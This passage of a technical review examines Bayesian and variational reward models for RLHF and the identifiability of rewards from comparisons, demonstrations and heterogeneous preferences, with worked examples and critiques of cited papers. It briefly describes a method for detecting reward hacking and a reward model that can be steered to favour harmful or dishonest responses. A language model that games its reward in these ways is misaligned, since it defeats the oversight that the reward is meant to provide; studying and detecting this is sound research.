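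The prior for w is a Dirichlet distribution, which covers all lists of weights that sum to 1, and the prior for z is a standard normal. One encoder reads the prompt and returns a Dirichlet distribution for w. Another reads the prompt and a response and returns a normal distribution for z. If y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, training maximises the ELBO

E[log P(y⁺ over y⁻ | w, z⁺, z⁻)] − KL(w) − KL(z⁺) − KL(z⁻)

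where each KL term compares an encoder's distribution with its prior. Neither encoder sees the vote, so two people who vote differently on the same pair get the same distribution over w.

This objective does not tie any weight to a named quality such as honesty. Liu and colleagues add a loss that pulls w towards a target computed from GPT-4's scores for the chosen response in the UltraFeedback dataset. But those scores measure how well the response did on each objective, not how much each objective mattered. Suppose the response's normalised scores are 1 for honesty, 0 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and −1 for helpfulness. The target weights are then 0.53 for honesty, 0.20 each for truthfulness and following instructions, and 0.07 for helpfulness, even if the response was chosen only because the other response was even less helpful.

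VRM beat an ordinary reward model on every part of RewardBench, most clearly on safety, where accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.4%. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, its training dataset, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.4%. Liu and colleagues also trained two language models using each reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with those of a reference model, VRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 39.8% to 50.4% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 55.3% to 52.0%. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 60.4% to 84.0%. GPT-4 labelled the training data and GPT-4o judged the responses, so these results are weak evidence about the "authentic human preferences" in the paper's title.

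The ablation casts doubt on the role claimed for the weights. Removing the extra loss did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that VRM can discover the objectives by itself. Another explanation is that z gives the decoder enough information, so accuracy does not depend on w representing objectives. Removing w would have tested this, but the ablation removed only the loss.

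Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It bounds the error on new comparisons by the training error plus a penalty of roughly the square root of D/(2N), where N is the number of comparisons and D is the sum of the KL terms over all of them. D grows with N, so if the KL terms average 0.3 per comparison, the penalty is about 0.39 with 60,000 comparisons and hardly any smaller with a million.

### A compressed code instead of a story

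Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make no claim about how people judge. The hidden variable in their model, InfoRM, is a compressed code s for the prompt and response. It should keep whatever helps to predict the choice and drop the rest, an approach known as an information bottleneck. In symbols, they want to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

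where X is the input, S the code, Y the choice, and I the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. This is too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

E[log P(y⁺ over y⁻ | s⁺, s⁻)] − β [KL(s⁺) + KL(s⁻)]

The encoder's distribution and the prior are both normal. With β = 1, this objective is exactly VRM's without w. Any effect z has on VRM's accuracy could therefore come from z acting as a compressed code, even if z corresponds to nothing in a rater's mind.

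Compression is a limited defence against surface cues because it removes only information that does not help predict raters' choices. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so training favours keeping it in the code.

Miao and colleagues also use the code to detect reward hacking. They map a language model's responses from before reinforcement learning into the space of codes, then measure how far later responses lie from that cluster. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the original responses vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a response 2 units away in the first direction has a distance of 2, but a response 1 unit away in the second has a distance of 10. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 flagged as hacked were consistently outliers. An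 ordinary reward model's internal representation did not show this pattern.

Reducing the reward in proportion to the distance discourages such outliers. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against an ordinary reward model with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also flagged the hacked responses. The distance measures unfamiliarity, so the penalty could also discourage responses that are new and better.

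### Sparse, non-negative factors

Duan and colleagues designed their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) to find factors that a person could name. It has 1,024 factors, each with a strength θ_k that depends on the response and a weight Φ_k that is the same for all responses. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the reward is the sum of θ_k Φ_k over all factors.

Suppose a short correct answer has a strength of 1.5 on a factor for substance and 0 on a factor for length, while a padded answer has 1 on substance and 2 on length. If the weights are 2 for substance and 1 for length, the padded answer scores higher, 4 to 3. If training lowers the weight for length to 0.1, the short answer scores higher, 3 to 2.2.

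Both θ and Φ have Gamma priors, which allow only positive values. The approximate posteriors are Weibull distributions, which are also positive and easy to sample in a way that lets training signals through. One draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes θ = λ(−log(1 − u))^(1/k), where the encoder supplies the scale λ and the shape k. With λ = 2, k = 2 and u = 0.5, θ is 1.67. Training maximises

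E[log P(y⁺ over y⁻ | θ⁺, θ⁻, Φ)] − η [KL(θ) + KL(Φ)]

with η = 0.00001.

Duan and colleagues say the priors make the factors sparse, meaning that most are near zero. But their algorithm uses the Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1 and gives a factor only a 10% chance of falling below 0.1. The KL terms are smallest when the posterior matches this prior, so they do not push most factors to zero. The zeros more likely come from the network's ReLU function, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Making η ten times smaller still gave 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 72.5% in the main experiment and 64.5% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

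The comparison with InfoRM also suggests that much of the gain does not require nameable factors. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, for two small base models and two amounts of training data:

| Base model | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | 40,000 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma (2B) | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 40,000 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
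| Gemma 2 (2B) | 400,000 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

BNRM had a clearer lead on held-out comparisons from the training collection, where it beat InfoRM by 0.8 to 3.3 points. It also performed well with bad labels. When a quarter of 40,000 labels were wrong, it scored 67.6% on RewardBench with the first Gemma model, compared with 61.1% for Bradley–Terry. However, BNRM's learning rate was five times the baselines'. That could explain part of its advantage, especially in small-data tests, where a model with a low learning rate has few training steps to catch up.

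#### Length and over-optimisation

On the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 with Bradley–Terry to 0.12 with BNRM, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still scored the worse response higher in nearly two thirds of the pairs. It evidently relies less on length but still rewards some other misleading feature, perhaps formatting.

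To test over-optimisation, Duan and colleagues generated up to 405 responses to each prompt, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and used a larger reward model to score the selections. With Gemma 2, the Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections higher scores than BNRM gave its own, but the larger model scored BNRM's selections higher. This is consistent with BNRM being harder to exploit, though the larger model was trained on the same collection of preferences and may share some of its biases.

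The evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. The paper reports that training on BNRM's rewards raised Llama 3.1 (8B)'s average over eight benchmarks by 12.2 points and a second model's by 6.6. Averaging the individual scores gives smaller gains, from 67.5 to 75.0 for Llama and from 62.1 to 62.3 for the second model. Nearly all of Llama's gain comes from a trivia test and a reading test, and four of the five rival methods did better than BNRM on the second model. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from Llama before and after this training. On average they preferred the new response in 51% of pairs and the old one in 31%, but one expert was fairly evenly split, at 52% to 42%.

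#### What the factors mean

GPT-5 named the factors by reading the responses that activated them most. Some of the names don't fit easily with the idea that factors capture what people value. Factor 343 represents safety refusals and polite alternatives in one analysis, but low-quality replies in another, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor has a positive weight, so it increases the reward for such replies. In a repeat run, the same factor appears under both "safety refusal" and "unsafe compliance".

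Duan and colleagues write that seven families of factors reappear in every run, but their table has gaps for three of the seven. They also argue that the decomposition is mathematically unique apart from the order and scale of the factors. But comparisons constrain only the total reward, so a total of 3 could come from one strong factor or several weak ones.

Another of their tests compares the factors with and without the shared weights. In 25.5% of test pairs, the strengths alone would favour the wrong response, but applying the weights corrects the ranking. Training adjusts the strengths and weights together and does not optimise the unweighted strengths to rank responses correctly, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

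### Steering with a few examples

Once trained, each of these models applies the same standards to everyone. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) proposes a model that reads some example preferences before it scores new responses. The hidden variable in this in-context reward model (ICRM) is the probability z that response A beats response B under the standard the examples illustrate.

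A Beta distribution represents uncertainty about z. It is the usual choice for an unknown probability because it is easy to update. The prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely. Each vote for A adds 1 to the first parameter, and each vote for B adds 1 to the second, so three votes for A and one for B give Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. This update is called conjugate because the prior and posterior belong to the same family.

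ICRM cannot count votes in this way, because its examples concern other prompts. Instead, its network reads them and outputs the posterior directly. For each response it gives a utility u and a confidence score c, which determine the mean μ and the concentration τ:

μ = logistic(u_A − u_B)

τ = 1 + log(1 + e^(c_A)) + log(1 + e^(c_B))

The posterior is Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ). If A is the chosen response and there are N examples, training minimises

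−E[log z] + (λ/N) KL(posterior ‖ Beta(1, 1))

Hong and colleagues prove that Beta(1 + N/λ, 1) minimizes this loss. With N = 8 examples and λ = 0.1, the training label for the pair therefore counts as 80 votes. The distribution's mean stays below 1, at 81/82, which limits overconfidence.

By the same reasoning, if only a share p of labels favour A, the best posterior for ICRM is Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ). Its mean rises with p, but its concentration is 2 + N/λ for every p. An ideally trained ICRM's confidence would therefore be the same whether the examples agreed or contradicted one another. As with AVRIL's variance, a setting the researchers choose determines the width.

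#### How well it steers

ICRM can follow standards that conflict with its training. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that the more harmful or dishonest response was marked as better, ICRM followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. They acknowledge that this makes misuse easier.

On ordinary preferences, ICRM's flexibility comes with lower accuracy when it has few examples. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.5% with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A larger Bradley–Terry model trained on the same collection of preferences scored 70.2% with no examples. Adding 64 examples to that model's input lowered its score to 67.8%, so a reward model has to be trained to use examples.

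Hong and colleagues also tested partial shifts by reversing a fraction of the examples and counting how many of ICRM's decisions reversed. They call this calibrated steerability. The error is zero if reversing 30% of the examples reverses 30% of the decisions. In contrast, if 30% of people hold the opposite view on every question, a model that is calibrated in the ordinary sense gives that view a probability of 0.3 each time and always sides with the majority, so none of its decisions reverse.

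Their ablation is more informative than those for VRM and BNRM because it separates the Beta distribution from the KL term. The table shows results with 32 examples. The trade-off score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well a model can satisfy both sides of a conflict between answering and refusing.

| Training objective | Steering error | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with examples | 0.26 | 0.93 |
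| Beta posterior, no KL term | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Beta posterior, fixed KL weight | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Beta posterior, KL weight λ/N | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The Beta posterior makes almost no difference by itself. The improvement comes from the KL term, a regularisation penalty that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely by pulling its predictions towards 50–50.

In a final experiment, ICRM learned to reward good mathematics from eight example pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. A small language model trained on ICRM's rewards solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4% when trained on a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4% when trained on rewards from a program that checks answers. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order could be due to chance. With λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the model trained on ICRM's rewards solved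 50.2%.

The reward in this experiment is utility multiplied by confidence, so shifting both responses' utilities by the same amount can change which one gets the higher reward. If response A has a utility of 1 and a confidence of 3, and response B has a utility of 2 and a confidence of 1, their rewards are 3 and 2. Subtracting 3 from both utilities leaves μ unchanged but makes the rewards −6 and −1, so B now has the higher reward.

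### Limited data or real disagreement?

A reward model may predict an even split between responses A and B because it has seen too little data or because people are divided. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and A wins 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. The variance of a single vote is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from not knowing the reward function (epistemic uncertainty) and 0.09 from the randomness of votes under each function (aleatoric uncertainty). More data would remove only the epistemic part. If A wins 50% of the time under both functions, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric.

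Duan and colleagues assign aleatoric uncertainty to the factor strengths θ and epistemic uncertainty to the shared weights Φ. The training objective does not support this division. If the reward gap between two responses is 2, the observed choice has a log-probability of −0.13. If noise makes the gap 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average log-probability falls to −0.36. For a given mean gap, less noise therefore always raises the first term of the ELBO, however much people disagree. Mean–variance models avoid this because, like QVIRL, they average the probabilities before taking the log.

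Only the KL term keeps θ from becoming certain, and BNRM gives that term 1/100,000 of the weight it would have under Bayes' rule, which would count it in full for every response. The spread of θ is therefore not a measure of disagreement. For Φ, Bayes' rule would count the KL term once for the whole dataset, or 0.000025 per comparison with 40,000 comparisons. This is reasonably close to η, so the spread of Φ might partly reflect limited data.

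#### Are the estimates calibrated?

*RewardUQ* compares four other ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Two train several versions of part of the model and measure how much the versions' scores differ. The third randomly switches off units in the network, and the fourth computes an approximate posterior for the final layer. The comparison does not include VRM, BNRM or ICRM.

On RewardBench, all four methods gave fairly well-calibrated predictions, with an average gap of less than 0.1 between predicted and observed probabilities. The upper and lower bounds on those probabilities had errors below 0.01. But this error counts only the cases in which the truth falls outside the bounds, so a model could score well by always setting them at 1% and 99%. The researchers had also rejected settings with poor calibration on validation data, which makes good results more likely.

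They therefore add a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. The posterior for the final layer usually did best, but ensembles of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed and train only a small part on top did much better with a Skywork reward model, already trained on about 26 million comparisons, than with a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. Methods that adapt the language model itself depended less on the starting model. Larger models also helped, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

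These tests all use fixed sets of responses. Reinforcement learning shifts a language model toward responses with high scores, including any that the reward model confidently overrates, so a reward model that is well calibrated on RewardBench may be poorly calibrated on the responses produced during training.

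## What the data can determine about a single reward

Unlimited feedback may not identify a reward function, even if everyone shares that function and responds exactly as the likelihood model predicts, because two different reward functions can give every possible response the same probability.

If R is the true reward, the reward functions that fit unlimited data equally well form the set

{R′ : p(y | q, R′) = p(y | q, R) for every question q and every response y}

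Here a question is anything that calls for a response, such as a pair of clips to compare or a state in which to act. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the set of rewards that the data cannot tell apart for many kinds of feedback. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same decision, so the paper also works out how much ambiguity each use of a reward can tolerate.

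### Comparisons and ratings

Unlimited comparisons determine β times the difference between two returns. If researchers know β and can compare clips of any length, they can determine the reward of every step that can occur. Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If people prefer the one-step clip 88% of the time and β is 1, the reward for that step is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

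When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes no comparison. Knox and colleagues described this problem for tasks that end at a goal. Comparing a clip with nothing could help determine the constant, but few researchers would ask people to do that. For chatbots, comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. These constants would matter to a developer who flags every response that scores below a fixed threshold.

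If β is unknown, neither demonstrations nor comparisons can determine the scale of the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming the wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, so the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. Scale matters when the reward is weighed against another term. In RLHF, for instance, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

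In comparison data, the only evidence of the size of the reward gap between two options is how often people mistakenly choose the one with the lower reward. Recovering rewards therefore depends on the exact form of the noise and on accurate frequencies for rare mistakes.

Ratings determine β(ψ_k − R(ξ)) for each cutpoint ψ_k and trajectory ξ, but not the level and scale that returns and cutpoints share. Researchers can fix both by convention, setting the first cutpoint to 0 and β to 1. If two cutpoints have known values, such as $10 and $20, those values fix the level and scale without a convention, much as Fang and colleagues' two thresholds do.

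### What demonstrations leave open

Demonstrations are consistent with a larger set of rewards, mainly because of potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over n steps the intermediate terms cancel, so the return changes by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). In an endless trajectory the first term goes to zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

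Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a noisy expert. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random, which leads to

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where Q and V include the future bonuses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists use closely related choice probabilities to study people's decisions over time, and that they face the same ambiguity. In the economists' version, the apparent randomness comes from influences that the researcher does not observe.

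Taking the log and combining the result with the Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Unlimited demonstrations determine the policy π but give no information about the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has V as its value function. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 reward values to infer. The demonstrations supply only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 10 values undetermined, one per state.

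(The formula also works for the Boltzmann model of Ramachandran and Amir if one divides π(a | s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state. Economists knew part of this result much earlier. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) credits Hotz and Miller with showing in 1993 that choice probabilities determine differences between the values of actions.)

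A second ambiguity appears if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 3 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 4 and 0, so the expert behaves the same way under both. Demonstrations from a perfect expert narrow down the reward even less than those from a noisy one, because they show which actions are best but not by how much.

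The table lists what cannot be determined about the reward, even with unlimited data from one fixed environment. Its entries apply when researchers know the noise level, the reward depends only on the state and action, and the data cover every step that can occur.

| Feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Comparisons of clips of equal length | At least a constant at every step |
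| Comparisons of complete trajectories, or ratings of them with unknown cutpoints | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Ratings of complete trajectories with known cutpoints | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state |
| Noisy demonstrations, or stops | Any potential shaping |
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Stops appear beside demonstrations because the hazard model depends only on how far each action falls short of the best one, and shaping does not change these shortfalls.

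### When the ambiguity is harmless

These ambiguities usually don't affect which policy is best in the environment where the data were collected. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy demonstrations, noisy comparisons and exact returns are each enough to identify that policy. Error-free comparisons can fail to identify it when outcomes are random, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble. Perfect demonstrations identify the best policy but generally not how the others rank. That is a drawback because training often stops short of the best policy, and the reward is then needed to rank imperfect ones.

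Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of feedback narrows the set whenever each kind rules out some rewards that the other allows. With unlimited data, adding comparisons of short clips to MAVRL's demonstrations would therefore help, but adding stops would not, because neither stops nor demonstrations can distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. With limited data, stops can still help by providing more evidence about the same shortfalls.

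A change of environment removes these guarantees, as a small example shows. A robot can stay where it is or switch between a hall and a workshop, and the discount factor is 0.9. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from hall to workshop | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the workshop | 1 | 0 |
| Switch from workshop to hall | 1 | −9 |

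Someone with the first reward wants the robot to be in the workshop, while someone with the second cares only about the robot switching rooms. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 0 in the hall and 10 in the workshop. Under both, the robot should go to the workshop and stay there, and the better action in each room has a Q-value 0.9 higher than the other. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 therefore chooses the better action 71% of the time under either reward.

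Now suppose the door jams so that a robot can still leave the workshop, but a robot in the hall stays there even if it tries to switch. Under the first reward, a robot in the workshop should stay, for a return of 10. Under the second, it should leave, for a reward of −9, and then keep trying to switch forever, receiving 9 each time, for a return of −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72. If the first reward is the true one, the return from this plan is 1 instead of 10.

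Cao and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. This holds only if the bonus depends on where the agent actually ends up. The second reward instead gives 9 for trying to switch, even if the agent does not arrive. Every attempt in the demonstrations succeeded, so they were consistent with a reward for either trying or arriving.

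Economists often set the reward of one action to zero in every state to obtain a unique answer. Doing this for "stay" selects the second reward.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this problem for rewards that can depend on the next state. If the transition probabilities change at all, two rewards can both fit the old data and still be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. A small change is enough because the differences between rewards that fit the data can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the other keeps the average the same. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the same adjustment changes the average by 20. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor. These are worst-case results,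 so they rule out a guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, but they don't show that transfer usually fails.

### Watching the expert somewhere else

Researchers can use the same sensitivity to distinguish the two previously equivalent rewards. Suppose they also observe the demonstrator in the two rooms with a working door and a discount factor of 0.5. Under the first reward, the better action is now ahead by 0.5, so the demonstrator chooses it 62% of the time. Under the second reward, it is ahead by 4.5, so the demonstrator chooses it 99% of the time.

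Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the experts' environments or discount factors differ enough. Each expert's policy gives a formula for R with its own unknown V. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action, with only two unknowns per state. The constant can never be determined because these tasks never end, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour.

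The test used 10 states and 5 actions. Six rewards trained from random starting points to fit one expert's policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, reproduced that policy almost exactly, but none recovered the true reward. Adding a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a test that researchers can run before collecting any data. When only the discount factor differs, they subtract each action's table of transition probabilities from the first action's table and stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack (its number of independent columns) is one less than the number of states. In the two-room example,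 "stay" minus "switch" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1 and there are two states, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

Two settings can pass the test and still be too similar to recover the reward accurately. In the two rooms, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 would pass, but small errors in the estimated policies would cause large errors in the reward. Researchers must also know both discount factors and be correct in assuming that the experts share a reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt to a changing environment, which makes it more plausible that the reward stays the same.

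Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts there are. If the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days affects nobody's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then never identifiable, even up to a constant. This bonus is harmless as long as no action can affect the weather.

They therefore ask the less demanding question of whether every reward that fits the observed experts will give an optimal policy in a particular new environment. This is true exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. On a grid with 400 states and changing wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

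Assumptions about the form of the reward can also remove ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity changes independently of what the firm does, so data from two experts in different environments was not enough to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues required the reward to be a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same data identified it exactly, with no free constant. The assumption was correct because they had built the true reward from those three features, but a researcher studying a real firm would have to guess which features to include.

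### What the prior decides

A Bayesian model makes such assumptions through its prior. Divide the reward into a part θ that affects the responses and a part φ that does not. Since the likelihood depends only on θ, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ, φ | D) = p(θ | D) p(φ | θ)

The second factor comes from the prior and does not involve the data. Changing φ while holding θ fixed leaves the likelihood unchanged, so feedback can shift beliefs about φ only if the prior links φ to θ. When β is unknown, changing β and rescaling the reward to compensate also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the priors on β and the reward's scale determine that scale.

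Suppose each of the four rewards in the two rooms has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited demonstrations with the working door determine two of the four dimensions, so half of the total prior variance remains. With five actions per state instead of two, a fifth would remain.

The posterior mean reward is 0.47 for staying in the workshop, −0.47 for staying in the hall and nearly zero for switching. A robot that plans with these means stays in the workshop after the door jams, as it should under the first reward. But the posterior still gives a 23% probability that leaving and pushing at the door forever would be better than staying. If the prior standard deviation is 10, that probability is 47%. More demonstrations with the working door would not change either probability.

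This can be read as justified uncertainty, since the demonstrations leave both rewards possible, and a robot that accounts for this can ask what its owner wants before leaving the workshop. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods instead tacitly assume a constant V, which amounts to assuming that the expert ignores the future. Rolland and colleagues list Bayesian methods among those that select one reward without any guarantee that it is the true one. This is a fair criticism of methods that keep only the posterior mean, but a full posterior does not select one reward.

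The opposing view is that the posterior makes an arbitrary choice of prior look like a finding, since nothing in the demonstrations supports 23% over 47%. A vague prior does not solve this, because a prior that is uniform over rewards is generally not uniform over Q-values. Researchers who put uniform priors on different quantities can therefore reach different posteriors from the same data.

The first reading also depends on an accurate posterior. MAVRL uses independent normals, which cannot represent correlations between rewards. As demonstrations accumulated in this example, the best such approximation would therefore shrink to a single point and no longer show the ambiguity.

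A conclusion that depends on the prior is convincing when the prior contains real knowledge, as in Ramachandran and Amir's dungeon game, where linking the rewards of neighbouring states made the estimates more accurate. When the prior was chosen only for convenience, researchers should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and see which decisions change. While the door works, every prior that allows the true reward leads to the same best policy. After the door jams, a robot using a prior centred on the second reward would leave the workshop, however many demonstrations it had seen.

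## What the data can determine about disagreement

Once researchers stop assuming that everyone shares one reward function, a split vote has several possible explanations. People may want different things, may have wavered, or may have had no preference and picked an answer because the form required one. A developer should personalise the model in the first case, average out the noise in the second and perhaps ask a better question in the third. Whether researchers can distinguish these cases depends on how they collect the data.

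### What comparisons record

If each vote comes from a different, anonymous person, even unlimited comparisons of A and B reveal only how often people choose A over B. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) treat these choice frequencies as the basic content of comparison data, whatever process produced them, and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them.

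A Bradley–Terry model can match the observed preference frequencies if and only if the odds of A beating B are the ratio of two positive scores, as in Luce's formula. The odds then multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. When the frequencies don't follow this rule, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

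The ranking produced by fitted rewards can depend on which pairs researchers chose to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) estimated the rewards of different groups from Pew Research Center surveys. Fitted rewards follow the Borda ranking, and in 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change that ranking.

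A perfect fit does not show that people share a reward, or even that anyone has one. Suppose a developer draws every winning response from a strong language model and every losing response from a weak one, independently of each other and without anyone judging the responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly. A response that the strong model produces four times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4.

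### Two options hide what three reveal

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers an unlimited number of anonymous people who each make one choice. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length and formality, and the weights vary from person to person. The aim is to recover the distribution of weights in the population.

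With a single feature, a person with weight w chooses A over B with probability logistic(wx), where x is how much more of the feature A has. Suppose half the people have weight w and the other half have −w. Then

P(A over B) = ½ logistic(wx) + ½ logistic(−wx) = ½

for every x, because the two logistic terms always sum to 1. The votes look the same whether the weights are ±1, ±5 or zero for everyone.

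Unequal groups are ambiguous too. A population in which 70% of people want long answers and 30% want short ones equally strongly produces the same votes as one in which 40% want long answers and 60% choose at random. Two-way votes show only how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite.

A third option removes this ambiguity. Suppose one option has a feature value of 1 and the others have 0. The table shows how often people choose the option with value 1.

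| Weights in the population | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 50% | 33% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% | 37% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% | 43% |

When the option has two rivals, people who like the feature can raise its share from a third to as much as 100%, but people who dislike the feature can only lower that share to zero, so the two groups' effects no longer cancel out.

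#### The proof and its conditions

The general proof comes from economics, where Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, studied how consumers' tastes vary. Let P(x) be the share of people who choose an option with feature value x when its rivals have 0, and let g(wx) be the probability that a person with weight w chooses it. P(x) is the average of g(wx) over people. Differentiating n times and setting x to 0 gives

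P⁽ⁿ⁾(0) = g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) E[wⁿ]

where E averages over people. Researchers can measure the left side from how choices change with the feature, and they know g. They can therefore solve for E[wⁿ] unless g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) is zero.

With two options, g is the logistic function, whose even derivatives are all zero at zero, so the data determine the average weight but not the average squared weight, which is needed to measure the spread. With three options, g(a) = eᵃ/(2 + eᵃ), whose second derivative at zero is 2/27, and its other derivatives there are also nonzero. The data therefore determine every average E[wⁿ]. These averages determine the whole distribution if they do not grow too fast with n, a requirement called the Carleman condition. Normal distributions meet it.

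The theorem also requires Gumbel noise, features that vary continuously around zero, and questions assigned independently of people's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether it extends to rewards that are nonlinear in the features.

Even when three-way choices identify the distribution, estimating it can take a lot of data. In the table, about 100 answers would put the 43% share two standard errors above 33%. If the feature value were 0.1 instead of 1, the shares would be 33.5% and 33.3%, and telling them apart would take about 400,000 answers.

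Two options can be enough under stronger assumptions. Bajari and colleagues describe an earlier result that holds if the features vary over their full range and one weight has the same known sign for everyone, for instance because everyone prefers accurate answers. They also show how to recover the spread if a person's weights on different features are statistically independent. But their formula divides by the average of one weight, so it fails for mirror-image groups, whose weights average zero.

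#### Sorting people into types

Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. EM-DPO assumes K types of people and uses expectation–maximisation to train one language model for each type.

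The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

γ_ik = η_k Π_j P_k(choice_ij) / Σ_l η_l Π_j P_l(choice_ij)

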